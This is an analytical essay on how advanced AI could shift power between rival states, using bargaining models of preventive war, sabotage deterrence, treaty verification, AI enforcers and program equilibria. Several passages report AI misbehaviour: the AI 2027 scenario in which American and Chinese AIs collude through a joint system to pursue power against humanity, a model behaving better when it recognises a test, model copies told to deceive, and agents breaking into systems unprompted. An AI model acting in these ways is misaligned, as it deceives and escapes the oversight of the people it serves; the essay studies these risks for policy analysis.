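AI forecasting might bring the two estimates closer together. Kreps imagines governments and companies each building systems that simulate a crisis, with common rules for the inputs and the format of the results. Leaders could then see how a blockade, for example, might look to the other side. The forecasts would not have to match exactly, but they would have to agree more closely when war would cost less. A and B can tolerate a 20-point disagreement if war costs each of them 10, but only an 8-point disagreement if it costs each of them 4.

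There is some evidence that better information helps states avoid deadly disputes. Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke found in 2021 that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to get into high-casualty military disputes. States with satellites also tend to be rich and well armed, which might explain part of the difference.

Fearon is doubtful about forecasts of war itself. Each war is a one-off event, and there is very little data to test a forecast against, so a government could not easily tell whether an AI's estimate was better than its generals' or badly misleading. Opponents can also make themselves harder to predict, for instance by tossing a coin to choose a line of attack.

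Each government would probably also trust its own system more than its rival's. Kreps's common rules would help only if both sides entered honest figures for their forces, and a state with a secret advantage has good reason not to. Forecasting therefore looks more useful for correcting misjudgements, such as mistaking the number of strikes for progress toward victory, than for uncovering what a rival is hiding.

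### What nuclear weapons protect

Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let one state safely conquer another that had well-protected nuclear weapons. To disarm such a state, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would all have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation. The defender could make this harder with decoys. A near-perfect missile shield would face similar problems, and a state worried about a rival's shield could deliver a bomb in other ways, such as smuggling it into the rival's country beforehand.

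The computer scientist David Parnas made much the same objection to President Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s. He resigned from its advisory panel because he thought nobody could trust software that had to work the first time, against an enemy free to change its weapons on the day of battle. Modern AI is far more capable than the systems he knew, but it could not be tested in a real nuclear war either.

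Suppose B has such weapons and that, if A won a conventional war, there would be a one in five chance of B destroying some of A's cities, a loss to A of 500. Winning would then be worth 100 − 0.2 × 500 = 0 to A. War would be worth −10 to A whether A's chance of winning was 0.5 or 0.7, so A would do better to leave B with everything than to fight. Better conventional AI would therefore not strengthen A's threat to fight.

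Fearon cites the real case of North Korea. The United States has a vastly larger economy and far more weapons of every kind, but these advantages have given it no noticeable ability to make Kim Jong Un's government stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can win even if it is weaker on the battlefield.

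The protection nuclear weapons provide depends on how much the defender cares about what is at stake. Few opponents would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over an uninhabited island. If the chance of retaliation were one in a hundred, A's expected loss from it would be 5, and a conventional victory would still be worth 95. Raising A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 would then increase the value of war to A from 37.5 to 56.5, a gain of 19, compared with 20 if there were no risk of retaliation. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take marginal territory even from a nuclear power, and he worries that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

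## When a fast-growing gap makes a deal impossible to keep

When both states can see that one has become stronger, they can agree on terms that reflect it. A future advantage is harder to handle, because the state about to gain it cannot commit to keeping today's terms once it is stronger. The other state may then launch a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later. Powell shows that this can happen even when both governments know all the facts.

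### Why B would attack first

Suppose the 100 that A and B dispute arrives as 10 in every period, like the yearly income from a canal. Both states value 10 next period as much as 9 now, a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + ... = 100. Each state has an even chance of winning a war now, and the winner takes the whole stream. War costs each side 10, so fighting now is worth 40 to B, as before.

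Suppose both governments know that A will finish a military AI system by next period and will then have a 0.9 chance of winning a war. A could then get 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 by fighting, so it will accept no less, and B can count on no more than 20. The most A can credibly leave B is all 10 of this period's income and 20 from next period on, which is worth 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 to B today. B can get 40 by fighting now, so it attacks.

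Both states would do better with a permanent equal split, which would give each 50. A can sincerely offer that split, but B knows that A could get 80 next period by breaking the deal.

### How large a shift a deal can survive

Powell compares the size of the shift with what peace saves. Write *M*A and *M*B for what A and B could each get by fighting now, *M*A′ for what A could get by fighting next period, *V* for the value of the whole stream and δ for the discount factor. Bargaining must break down if

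δ*M*A′ − *M*A > *V* − (*M*A + *M*B).

The left side is how much A's position improves, and the right side is the value war would destroy. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 80 − 40 = 32 and the right side is 100 − 80 = 20, so no peaceful deal can hold.

The deal survives if A's future chance of winning stays below about 0.77. At 0.75, A could get 65 by fighting, which leaves up to 35 for B, so the best deal for B is worth 10 + 0.9 × 35 = 41.5. At 0.8, the best deal is worth only 37 to B, so B attacks.

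A slower rise can also save the deal. If A's chance reached 0.9 in two even steps, A could let B have all the income for two periods and a share worth 20 after that. This deal is worth 35.2 to B, still less than 40. With three even steps, B could have all the income for three periods, which would raise the deal's value to 41.7. But the rise has to be gradual. If A's chance stayed at 0.5 for two more periods and then jumped to 0.9, B would attack just before the jump.

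### Deterrence by sabotage

So far B has had to choose between war and waiting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that B could instead sabotage the AI project that would make its rival stronger. The paper is concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it alone and kept control of it might dominate every rival, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone, so rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

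A state could start with espionage, then use hackers or insiders to secretly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think the defender could do little about this. Moving a large data centre deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long, and a rival could sabotage the site before it opened.

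Suppose sabotage costs B 5 and keeps A's chance of winning at 0.5, and the two then split the stream equally. B gets 45, more than it would get from war or from waiting. If A expects the sabotage, it has no reason to pay for the project. In this version nobody has to fight, and B may never have to carry out the sabotage.

The result changes if A might respond to sabotage with war. Suppose both states have nuclear weapons, so a war now would leave B with −100. Suppose also that A's new system would make B's weapons useless. Waiting is still worth 28 to B. Sabotage is worth 45 if A accepts it and −100 if A retaliates, so B should try it only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below about 12 percent. If A knows that B thinks the chance is higher, the threat of sabotage won't deter A from building the system.

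Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff needs maintenance. They want governments to tell each other how they would respond to specific acts, to build data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. AI systems might do the inspections and report only whether a site complied.

They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and Powell's article suggests another reason it might not. A state may prefer war to a stable balance if the balance costs too much to maintain. If A and B each had to spend 2 per period on watching and threatening each other, the total would come to 20 each. An equal split would then be worth only 30 to each of them, which is less than the 40 that war is worth.

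### Would a rival really do it?

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the sabotage argument into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that China then acts strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months. The third is that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives these premises probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 percent, the last two conditional on the earlier ones, so the probability that all three hold is about 25 percent.

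These probabilities are one analyst's judgements, and the total is sensitive to them. It would be 51 percent if each premise were 80 percent likely, and 12.5 percent if each were 50 percent likely.

China might hold back from sabotage because it fears escalation or expects to catch up by copying American models. It also has no obvious moment to act, since the United States could add computing power in steps that each seem too small to justify a war. Delaney replies that an unclear threshold can still deter. NATO has never spelled out exactly what would make a member shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no member would.

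American voters do not care much about dominating China but would care about a nuclear war. China could also make it easier for Washington to give way by limiting its own AI in return. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, or might keep training models in protected or scattered data centres.

Delaney notes that anyone who favours the standoff, which rests on the threat of sabotage, should not want American AI companies to have the strongest security, because rivals need to see what the companies are doing and be able to stop it by hacking instead of with missiles. Weaker security would also make the models easier to steal.

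### What nuclear weapons do to the argument

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, question whether the leader in AI would gain the power to dominate a nuclear rival. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Like Fearon, they think disarming such a rival could be very hard. The weapons are not on a network that a hacker could enter directly, and physics limits how far away even much better sensors could detect the sound of a submarine's engine in rough water.

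If they are right, Delaney's first premise fails for a rival with a secure arsenal. The risk of losing cities would keep A's value of fighting low, as in the earlier nuclear example, even if A's chance of winning rose to 0.9. A could not then credibly threaten to take 80, so B would have no reason to attack.

Goldstein and Salib are not certain that deterrence would hold, and they worry about what a government would do if it had doubts. It might give more officers the authority to launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. It might also hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to set off a nuclear winter. These steps would make B harder to disarm, and so reduce the shift in power, but they would raise the chance of an accidental nuclear war.

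Goldstein and Salib also expect that a state with much better AI could win more proxy wars even if its rivals' arsenals stayed intact. Rivals seem less likely to launch a preventive attack over such losses, since a state that would not risk nuclear war to save a distant partner has little reason to risk it to stop the AI that threatens that partner.

### What RAND's authors add

Strategists disagree widely about how likely AI is to provoke a preventive attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a RAND study by Burdette and colleagues at the low end. The low estimate bears mainly on Delaney's second premise, that a frightened rival would act.

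Karl Mueller, in an essay for the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. This makes Goldstein and Salib's argument less reassuring. B would attack if it thought A's chance was about to reach 0.9, even if A's system later turned out to be worthless.

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack into protection, threats of punishment, and reassurance. Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed, for example by hiding or hardening the AI facilities. Threats of punishment make the consequences of an attack worse for the attacker, but they work poorly against sabotage or assassination if the victim can't prove who was responsible. Reassurance makes peace more attractive, through openness or agreements to share technology.

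Protecting data centres conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which depends on both sides staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather governments agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They fear that even rumours of fortification could make a rival think it was running out of time.

### Whether faster progress could be safer

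Sarah Kreps argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the period before AGI arrives is the riskiest, because uncertainty about AI is more dangerous than its power. She cites the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty led to repeated crises. Faster development would shorten the period of confusion, provided that governments could use test results and the scale of training to judge roughly how far others had got.

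The argument works better for problems of private information than for commitment problems. In Powell's example, both sides already know everything, and B attacks because it knows it is about to lose. Greater openness would only make that clearer to B, and faster progress would bring the loss closer. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain likewise made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims and became more willing to fight as it grew surer of them.

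Kreps could still be right if the leading states advanced together. If better AI strengthened A and B equally, A's chance of winning would stay at 0.5, and faster progress would do no harm in the model. But Delaney thinks faster progress could widen the gap, because a small lead might grow quickly once AI systems do most AI research.

Very fast progress could also avert a preventive attack by leaving B no time to notice and respond, though Kreps does not propose this. Delaney thinks a rise over months or years would give a rival enough warning to act, while a slower rise might never produce a decisive lead.

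Openness also creates a commitment problem, as Kreps admits, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own could end up at a disadvantage. She suggests that states open up in small steps that each side can check, starting with evidence that outsiders can partly observe, such as computing hardware and energy use.

### Remedies and the terms they change

The next table shows how much each kind of remedy would have to achieve on its own in the example, where A's chance is due to jump to 0.9.

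| Remedy | What it changes | What would stop B from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the shift | A's chance of winning in future | No more than about 0.77 next period, or 0.9 reached in three even steps |
| Share gains that depend on peace | The value of peace from next period | A rise from 100 to about 113 |
| Make A forfeit something if it uses its advantage | A's value of fighting next period | A fall from 80 to about 67 |
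| Protect A against an early attack | B's chance of winning now | A fall from 0.5 to 0.38 |
| Punish an early attack | B's cost of fighting now | A rise from 10 to 22 |

Shared gains help only if A would lose them by fighting. Suppose cooperation on AI would add 15 to the value of the stream from next period on, and war would destroy that addition. A still demands 80, but B can now have 35, and the deal is worth 41.5 to B. If A's AI would produce the extra 15 whatever happened to B, A could demand 95, leaving B with 20 again. A promise to share new medicines would therefore reassure B less than a business that neither country could run without the other.

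Sharing the technology itself would add to the gains from peace and narrow the gap, but it is the remedy a leading state is least likely to accept. President Trump has made clear that he does not want the United States to share its lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

### Showing that an advantage will go unused

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. If it made a public promise, it would lose something by breaking its word, but the loss would have to be larger than the gain. In the example, A would have to lose at least 13 by breaking the promise. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and a state that no longer needed other countries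 would care less about their opinion.

A could not prove its good intentions by spending money now, either. An aggressive government would pay the same amount, because it has more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack until its AI is ready. The payment also would not change A's choice next period.

A deposit that A would lose by attacking is more promising. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit would have to be very large, because AI might create fortunes much larger than today's. A government strong enough to overpower its rival might also be able to take the chips back, though it would be harder to strike in two places at once.

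The most complete reassurance would be to make misuse impossible, for example with AI that refused to help attack another country's sovereignty. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also need proof that no secret model lacked the restriction, and that the restricted model would not help build an unrestricted successor. Even a model that refused all military work could make discoveries that others turned into weapons.

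More modest steps are available now. A developer could write respect for sovereignty into the document that sets out how its models should behave, and Congress could demand a larger say in any decision to strike first. These would be weak guarantees, partly because a government's intentions can change with its leaders or its power. Patell and Guest recommend combining several of them.

Weak guarantees may be enough to prevent an attack if B is unsure that the danger is real. Suppose B thinks that A's chance of winning may jump to 0.9 next period but will otherwise stay at 0.5 permanently. If A's chance does not jump, A could credibly leave B as much as 60. B should not attack as long as it thinks the probability of a jump is below two-thirds. A measure that lowered B's estimate from 70 to 60 percent would prevent the attack, although it would not solve the commitment problem if the jump were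 certain.

### Limits on AI, and how they end

An agreement to limit AI would slow the shift directly, but its members would also have to think about what happens when it ends. Finke considers an agreement in which China and the members of NATO cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Models would still improve through better data and algorithms. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

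Finke envisages raising the cap in gradual steps, and the example supports this approach. A sudden end to the agreement would be more dangerous. If developers expected it to lapse on a known date, they could spend the preceding years preparing to expand, and the fastest would jump ahead afterwards. A rival that foresaw this would have a reason to attack before that date.

The right conditions for relaxing the cap depend on the capability gap when the agreement begins. Finke starts from the estimated seven-month American lead and assumes that the United States mainly wants to reduce the risks of AI. A larger lead would let the agreement rely more on accurate tests of whether AI had become safe, such as the judgement of an expert council, and less on conditions that are easy to verify. This is likely because a leader with years to spare can tolerate some doubt about whether its rival is cheating.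 If the lead is only a few months, one hidden training run could reverse it, so both sides will want a condition they can easily verify, such as a fixed date.

Finke would also let a member leave at four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. The notice period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up. That country would need about four months to build a data centre, so members would have time to respond before it overtook them. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if there were no such country.

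The same clause could also worry a rival inside the agreement. If the United States gave notice while it was seven months ahead, four months' notice would not give China enough time to catch up at its earlier pace. A longer notice period would give China more time to adjust, but it would also leave members exposed for longer to a country outside the agreement. The 1972 treaty on missile defences let a member withdraw over extraordinary events, and the United States did so in 2002.

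### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the dialogue would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

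The United States calls its dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept referring to artificial intelligence, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that after the summit the incident channel still had no starting date, and nobody had defined which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when an incident was serious enough to report to the other country.

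By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue was established and that the two countries were still setting up the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the round planned for November settled any of the open details. The known results by December 2026 were a forum and a planned warning channel, with no announced limit on the AI that either country may build.

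A warning channel could still prevent an accidental war. Some AI agents have already broken into computer systems without anyone ordering them to. If governments expect sabotage, they could easily mistake such a break-in for the first step of an attack, and a quick explanation might stop them from retaliating. But the channel would not change the 28 that A can credibly leave B.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief makes China less likely to agree to limits that would keep it in second place. It also gives China less reason to attack, because a state that expects to catch up does not expect to be left with 20.

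## Whether AI could enforce a settlement between rivals

In the last example, a permanent equal split of the income would give A and B 50 each, which is better for both than war. B attacks because A could take 80 once its new military system is ready. B could rely on the equal split if somebody could make A lose more than the 30 it would gain by breaking the deal. *Freeing Thucydides*, a 2026 essay, makes the boldest case that advanced AI could enforce such a deal.

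### The case for full delegation

*Freeing Thucydides* takes its title from the Thucydides trap, the danger that a declining power will fight a rising one while it still can. The essay credits the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris with the idea that AI could end such traps, and calls the argument speculative. If AI lets one state outgrow all the others, that state may dominate them. But if no state can be sure of winning, the essay argues that the rivals would all gain by having their AIs negotiate a settlement, then handing their military power to an AI system that enforces it.

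Governments have agreed to be bound by a higher enforcer before. The American states gave control of their armed force to a federal government, and European Union members gave up some sovereignty in return for enforced cooperation. But rival powers have never trusted a global institution with enough force to bind them. The author thinks an AI system could plausibly come with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer.

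Leaders might reach this point gradually. As armies and economies come to run on AI, the systems negotiating the settlement would be ones leaders already trust with critical work. Those systems could also explain why the deal is better than the alternative.

The argument requires that the AIs be able to construct such a deal and that the humans trust the AIs. The author guesses, without much confidence, that sufficiently powerful AIs could construct one, and doesn't regard trust as a great obstacle.

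### Whether the AIs could construct the deal

Two states with incompatible goals can still agree to a lottery weighted by their strength, which is less destructive than a war. In the earlier example, A and B could toss a coin for something they could not divide, but the loser could still fight, with an expected payoff of 40. An enforcer that could impose a loss of more than 40 would deter the loser from fighting.

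The exception is spite. If each state valued the other's losses as much as its own gains, the destruction of war would no longer count as a cost, and neither state would gain from a settlement. The author calls this case contrived. Milder spite is easier to imagine between old enemies, and it would still narrow the bargaining range. If A and B each valued a point lost by the other at half a point gained, the range would shrink from 40–60 to about 47–53.

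A government could also forbid its AIs to bargain, but the author argues that leaders could get around the ban by bargaining directly or using other AIs, unless the country had already bound itself not to make deals.

It would be harder for each side to verify that the other was keeping the bargain and that the enforcer would do as promised. The author accepts that every method of checking must itself be checked, but argues that verification only has to be good enough for an agreement, not perfect.

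An enforcer that can impose heavy penalties can deter cheating with much weaker inspection. Suppose a settlement gives states A and B 50 each and forbids A's new system. If A finishes the system in secret, it can take 80. If B catches A first and attacks while the odds are still even, A gets 40. Deterring A then requires at least a 75 percent chance of catching it. If an enforcer could take away A's whole share, a 37.5 percent chance would be enough.

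The risk of false accusations limits how harsh the enforcer can be. If it wrongly took A's share of 50 one time in five, an honest A would expect only 40, no more than it could get by fighting now. The forfeited share should not go to B, because that would give B a reason to plant evidence.

As with panels of AI judges, adding checks helps only if they fail in different cases. A commenter on *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* worries that tools built on the same family of models could share blind spots and favour the same positions.

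### Observing what each side does

Forethought has sketched an AI auditor that, much like a mediator that checks secret evidence, would report its conclusions and keep none of the data. Two rivals, A and B, would hire it together and agree on its questions. It could ask A for anything important that seems to be missing, and it would also tell both sides how good its access was and whether anybody tried to mislead it.

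Current models can search documents and flag inconsistencies, but faked files remain a problem. Forethought considers confidential monitoring technologically difficult because the most useful versions may need very high reliability. It suggests starting with legal, financial and supply-chain audits, and building prototypes that try to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one. More ambitious versions would include hardware that proves which program is running and that the program can't leak or keep data.

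Some promises are easier to check from outside. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large AI training runs and dangerous research. Their plan relies on verification because the parties do not trust each other. *Article VII* of a draft treaty on AI lists ways to verify how data centres use their chips, including inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and heat. Inspectors could also rerun a declared computation at another site to check the declaration.

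These methods work best at known sites, so *Article V* would gather AI chips into declared facilities. The Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*, an interview, raises the fear of a secret project in an underground base. It also cites seismic monitoring, which made treaties against nuclear tests possible. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because a hidden data centre would not produce the seismic signals that a nuclear test does.

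Governments do not need to wait for better technology to begin. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies. That looks feasible for companies if both governments want it, but armies would be less willing to let human auditors in.

### Judging a breach and applying the penalty

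Suppose A moves troops near the disputed territory and calls it an exercise. Cameras can show the troops, but somebody still has to decide whether the move breaks the agreement. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, acknowledges that it is similarly hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

In Forethought's design for automated arbitration, the system reads the agreement, and both parties confirm the system's interpretation before they go ahead. If a dispute arises, it collects records, interviews each side and simulates a debate between reasonable views. A party that submits evidence very likely to be fraudulent gets a small extra penalty. Either side can pay for a deeper automated review, or pay more to bring in human auditors.

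Language models can already do basic versions of this, but Forethought says they can't yet handle conflicting digital evidence about real-world events. It also says the full design requires fairness and neutrality that are unattainable today. These gaps are serious because the enforcer's judgement could start a military operation.

Financial penalties are the easiest to automate. If both states deposited funds with a third party, software could release them after a ruling and impose larger penalties if a state continued to defy it. In the example, A's deposit would have to exceed 30 and stay out of A's reach, like the chips that Patell and Guest would place abroad. States can already do this, but they would have to agree on who holds the money.

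Harsher penalties currently depend on governments. The options discussed in the talk on the proposed treaty range from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on rivals to sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance. This penalty needs no common enforcer, but each government decides when to impose it. An AI with its own weapons would take that decision away from governments. No public test shows that a model could use such weapons only when the rules required it, and the models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises escalated often enough to make the idea unattractive for now.

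Better defences could reduce the need for penalties. *Coercive Cooperation* describes how advanced AI might help states deploy large numbers of tightly constrained defensive weapons, with ways to verify what those weapons can do. If such defences kept A's future chance of winning at 0.6, fighting would be worth 50 to A, the same as the equal split, so A would gain nothing by breaking the deal. These systems are still conjecture, but they would not require A and B to give one machine power over both.

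### Building and holding an enforcer together

An enforcer is useless to one rival if the other controls it. Leaving each country to police itself would not solve the problem. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* warns that regulators in China lack independence, and that the central government, local officials and companies could press them to relax a treaty's rules.

*Freeing Thucydides* suggests that the rivals' AIs could train a successor together. The two sides might agree on the training data and code, monitor the training on shared computers, and test the result separately before either relied on it. Engineers from two countries could do much of this now. They could not yet prove that the finished model had no hidden loyalty to one side, and the essay accepts that someone could subtly sabotage it.

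The essay also proposes joint custody of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The two governments could, for example, encrypt the weights and split the key so that neither could run or alter the system alone. Cryptographers have known how to split keys since the 1970s.

It is hard to decide how many keys the system should require. If both governments' keys are required, A can withhold its key just when it is about to be punished. If either key is enough, A can try to change the system by itself. Giving a third party a key and requiring any two of the three would prevent both problems as long as the third party stayed neutral. But the rivals would then need to find a neutral party, which they had hoped to avoid by using AI.

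Joint custody would also cover only the software. An enforcer needs computers, electricity, communications and perhaps weapons, all of which would be on some state's territory, and that state might cut the power even if it could not change the weights.

### Promises written in code

AI could also make promises credible without a separate enforcer. Suppose each of two states must choose whether to disarm. If both disarm, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one disarms, it gets 0 and its armed rival gets 5. Each state does better by staying armed whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival disarms and 1 instead of 0 if its rival stays armed. Both therefore stay armed and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had disarmed. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

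*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game by having each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. Suppose both states submit a program that disarms if the other program is identical to it and otherwise stays armed. The programs match, so both states disarm and each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program stays armed and A gets at most 1. Neither state can gain by changing its program alone, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

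He also proved, more generally, that programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the running example, where each state can secure 40 by fighting, that includes every division that gives A between 40 and 60. A and B would still have to bargain over which division to write into their programs.

Conditional promises are common in ordinary life. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts and sellers' promises to match a competitor's price. A court enforces a contract, whereas Tennenholtz's programs need only a computer that runs both. But the computer in his model determines each player's choice and need not carry it out, so a government could submit a program that chose to disarm and then keep its missiles. The promise binds a state only if the program controls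 the weapons.

Tennenholtz's rule is also fragile. A harmless change to one program, such as an added comment, makes the two programs differ and ends the cooperation, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that instead look for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. They can cooperate with programs written differently, but never with one that defects.

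Another approach is to run the other program and see what it does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this treats two programs alike if they behave alike. Two programs that simulate each other could run forever, but designers can prevent this by making each one cooperate without simulating the other on a small random share of runs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends the idea to players with private information, which is closer to the position of rival states.

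Language models can read simple programs of this kind fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. An error rate of about one in eight would be too high for a disarmament treaty, but these models date from 2025 and later ones may do better.

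Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximise their score, some to maximise it without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents. They also simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could become established, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the type told only to maximise its score always took over. Letting players read each other's code therefore allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

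### Why reading a model's weights is not enough

The programs in these experiments consist of rules that a person or another program can follow line by line. A neural network's behaviour instead comes from billions of numbers set by training. An inspector can copy all of them and still not know what the model will do in an untested situation. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes this, though its author hopes that superhuman AIs would be better inspectors.

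An inspector could run the model on many test cases, as in the simulation approach. But a sophisticated model might recognise a test and behave better than it would in a real crisis. Its behaviour also depends on its instructions and the information it receives, so A could run the model honestly in every test and give it different instructions later.

Tennenholtz's original rule carries over to neural networks in one respect. As with a frozen AI arbitrator, two governments can check that they hold identical copies of a model, even if neither understands it. This would make joint training more useful, since A and B would no longer have to compare two unfamiliar systems. They would share one that both had tested, along with any faults it had.

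### The treaty AI in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional forecast by the AI Futures Project, shows what could happen if rivals relied on the same flawed enforcer. In its darker ending, an American AI called Agent-5 and its Chinese counterparts design a joint system, Consensus-1, as a compromise between them. Human leaders hope it will keep the peace between their countries. But Agent-5's real mission is to make the world safe for its predecessor, Agent-4, whose goals are to do research and gain power. The compromise therefore serves the AIs on both sides, and humanity does not survive.

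The story's writers chose what its AIs wanted, so it is not evidence that a treaty AI would behave this way, but it does illustrate a gap between the two conditions in *Freeing Thucydides*. The AIs can construct a deal and the humans trust them, but the deal is not the one the humans think they are getting. Joint inspection of the enforcer protects each country from the other, though it gives little protection if the inspecting systems share an aim that neither government knows about.

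One reader of the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) objected that the scenario treated Consensus-1 as an impartial arbiter and assumed that humans would remain in charge of it.

### Whether leaders would trust it in time

Leaders already rely on AI for military planning, but this is weaker evidence of trust than the essay suggests. A president who dislikes an AI tool can order his officials to stop using it, as Trump did with Anthropic's models, but an AI could enforce a settlement only if leaders had no such power over it. A leader who trusts his own AI to plan air strikes also might not accept its advice to trust a machine that a rival helped build.

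A stronger argument is that a leader has to trust the enforcer only enough to prefer it to the alternative. Suppose B would get 50 if the enforcer worked and nothing if it failed. Since B can get 40 by attacking now, it should accept the enforcer only if it thinks the chance of success is at least 80 percent. If both states had nuclear weapons and an attack would leave B with −100, B's best alternative would be to wait, which is worth 28. A 56 percent chance would then be enough. A desperate government might therefore accept a less reliable enforcer than a secure government would.

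Rivals may run out of time before even that much trust exists. One commenter on *Freeing Thucydides* argued that as the stakes rise, uncertainty about who will win could become intolerable and lead to war instead of a deal. Another asked why AI would improve coordination faster than it increases the risk of one actor taking everything. The author accepts that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but expects higher stakes to also push rivals to negotiate.

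The commenters have the stronger argument, at least where power is shifting quickly. Pressure to negotiate helps B only if a trustworthy enforcer is ready before A's new system is. *AI 2027* describes such a failure in its other storyline. China fears an insurmountable American lead and wants both countries to slow down. Engineers on both sides have worked on ways to verify a deal, but neither government is convinced that these methods can guarantee the other's honesty, and the diplomats achieve nothing.

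The most direct reply to this objection is to slow AI development first. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the AI Futures Project was proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and making AI companies more transparent. A slowdown would also need verification, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that whether AI agreements are politically feasible can depend on it. But counting chips and inspecting data centres is much easier than proving what a superhuman enforcer will do, so states could attempt it sooner.

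### A settlement that never ends

A perfect enforcer would preserve the terms the parties had when they created it. If A and B sign while the odds of war are even, B can have 50 permanently. If they sign after A's chance of winning reaches 0.9, A will demand at least 80 and B will never have more than 20. A therefore has reason to delay the settlement and B to hurry it, and the future distribution of power could depend on a difference of a few months.

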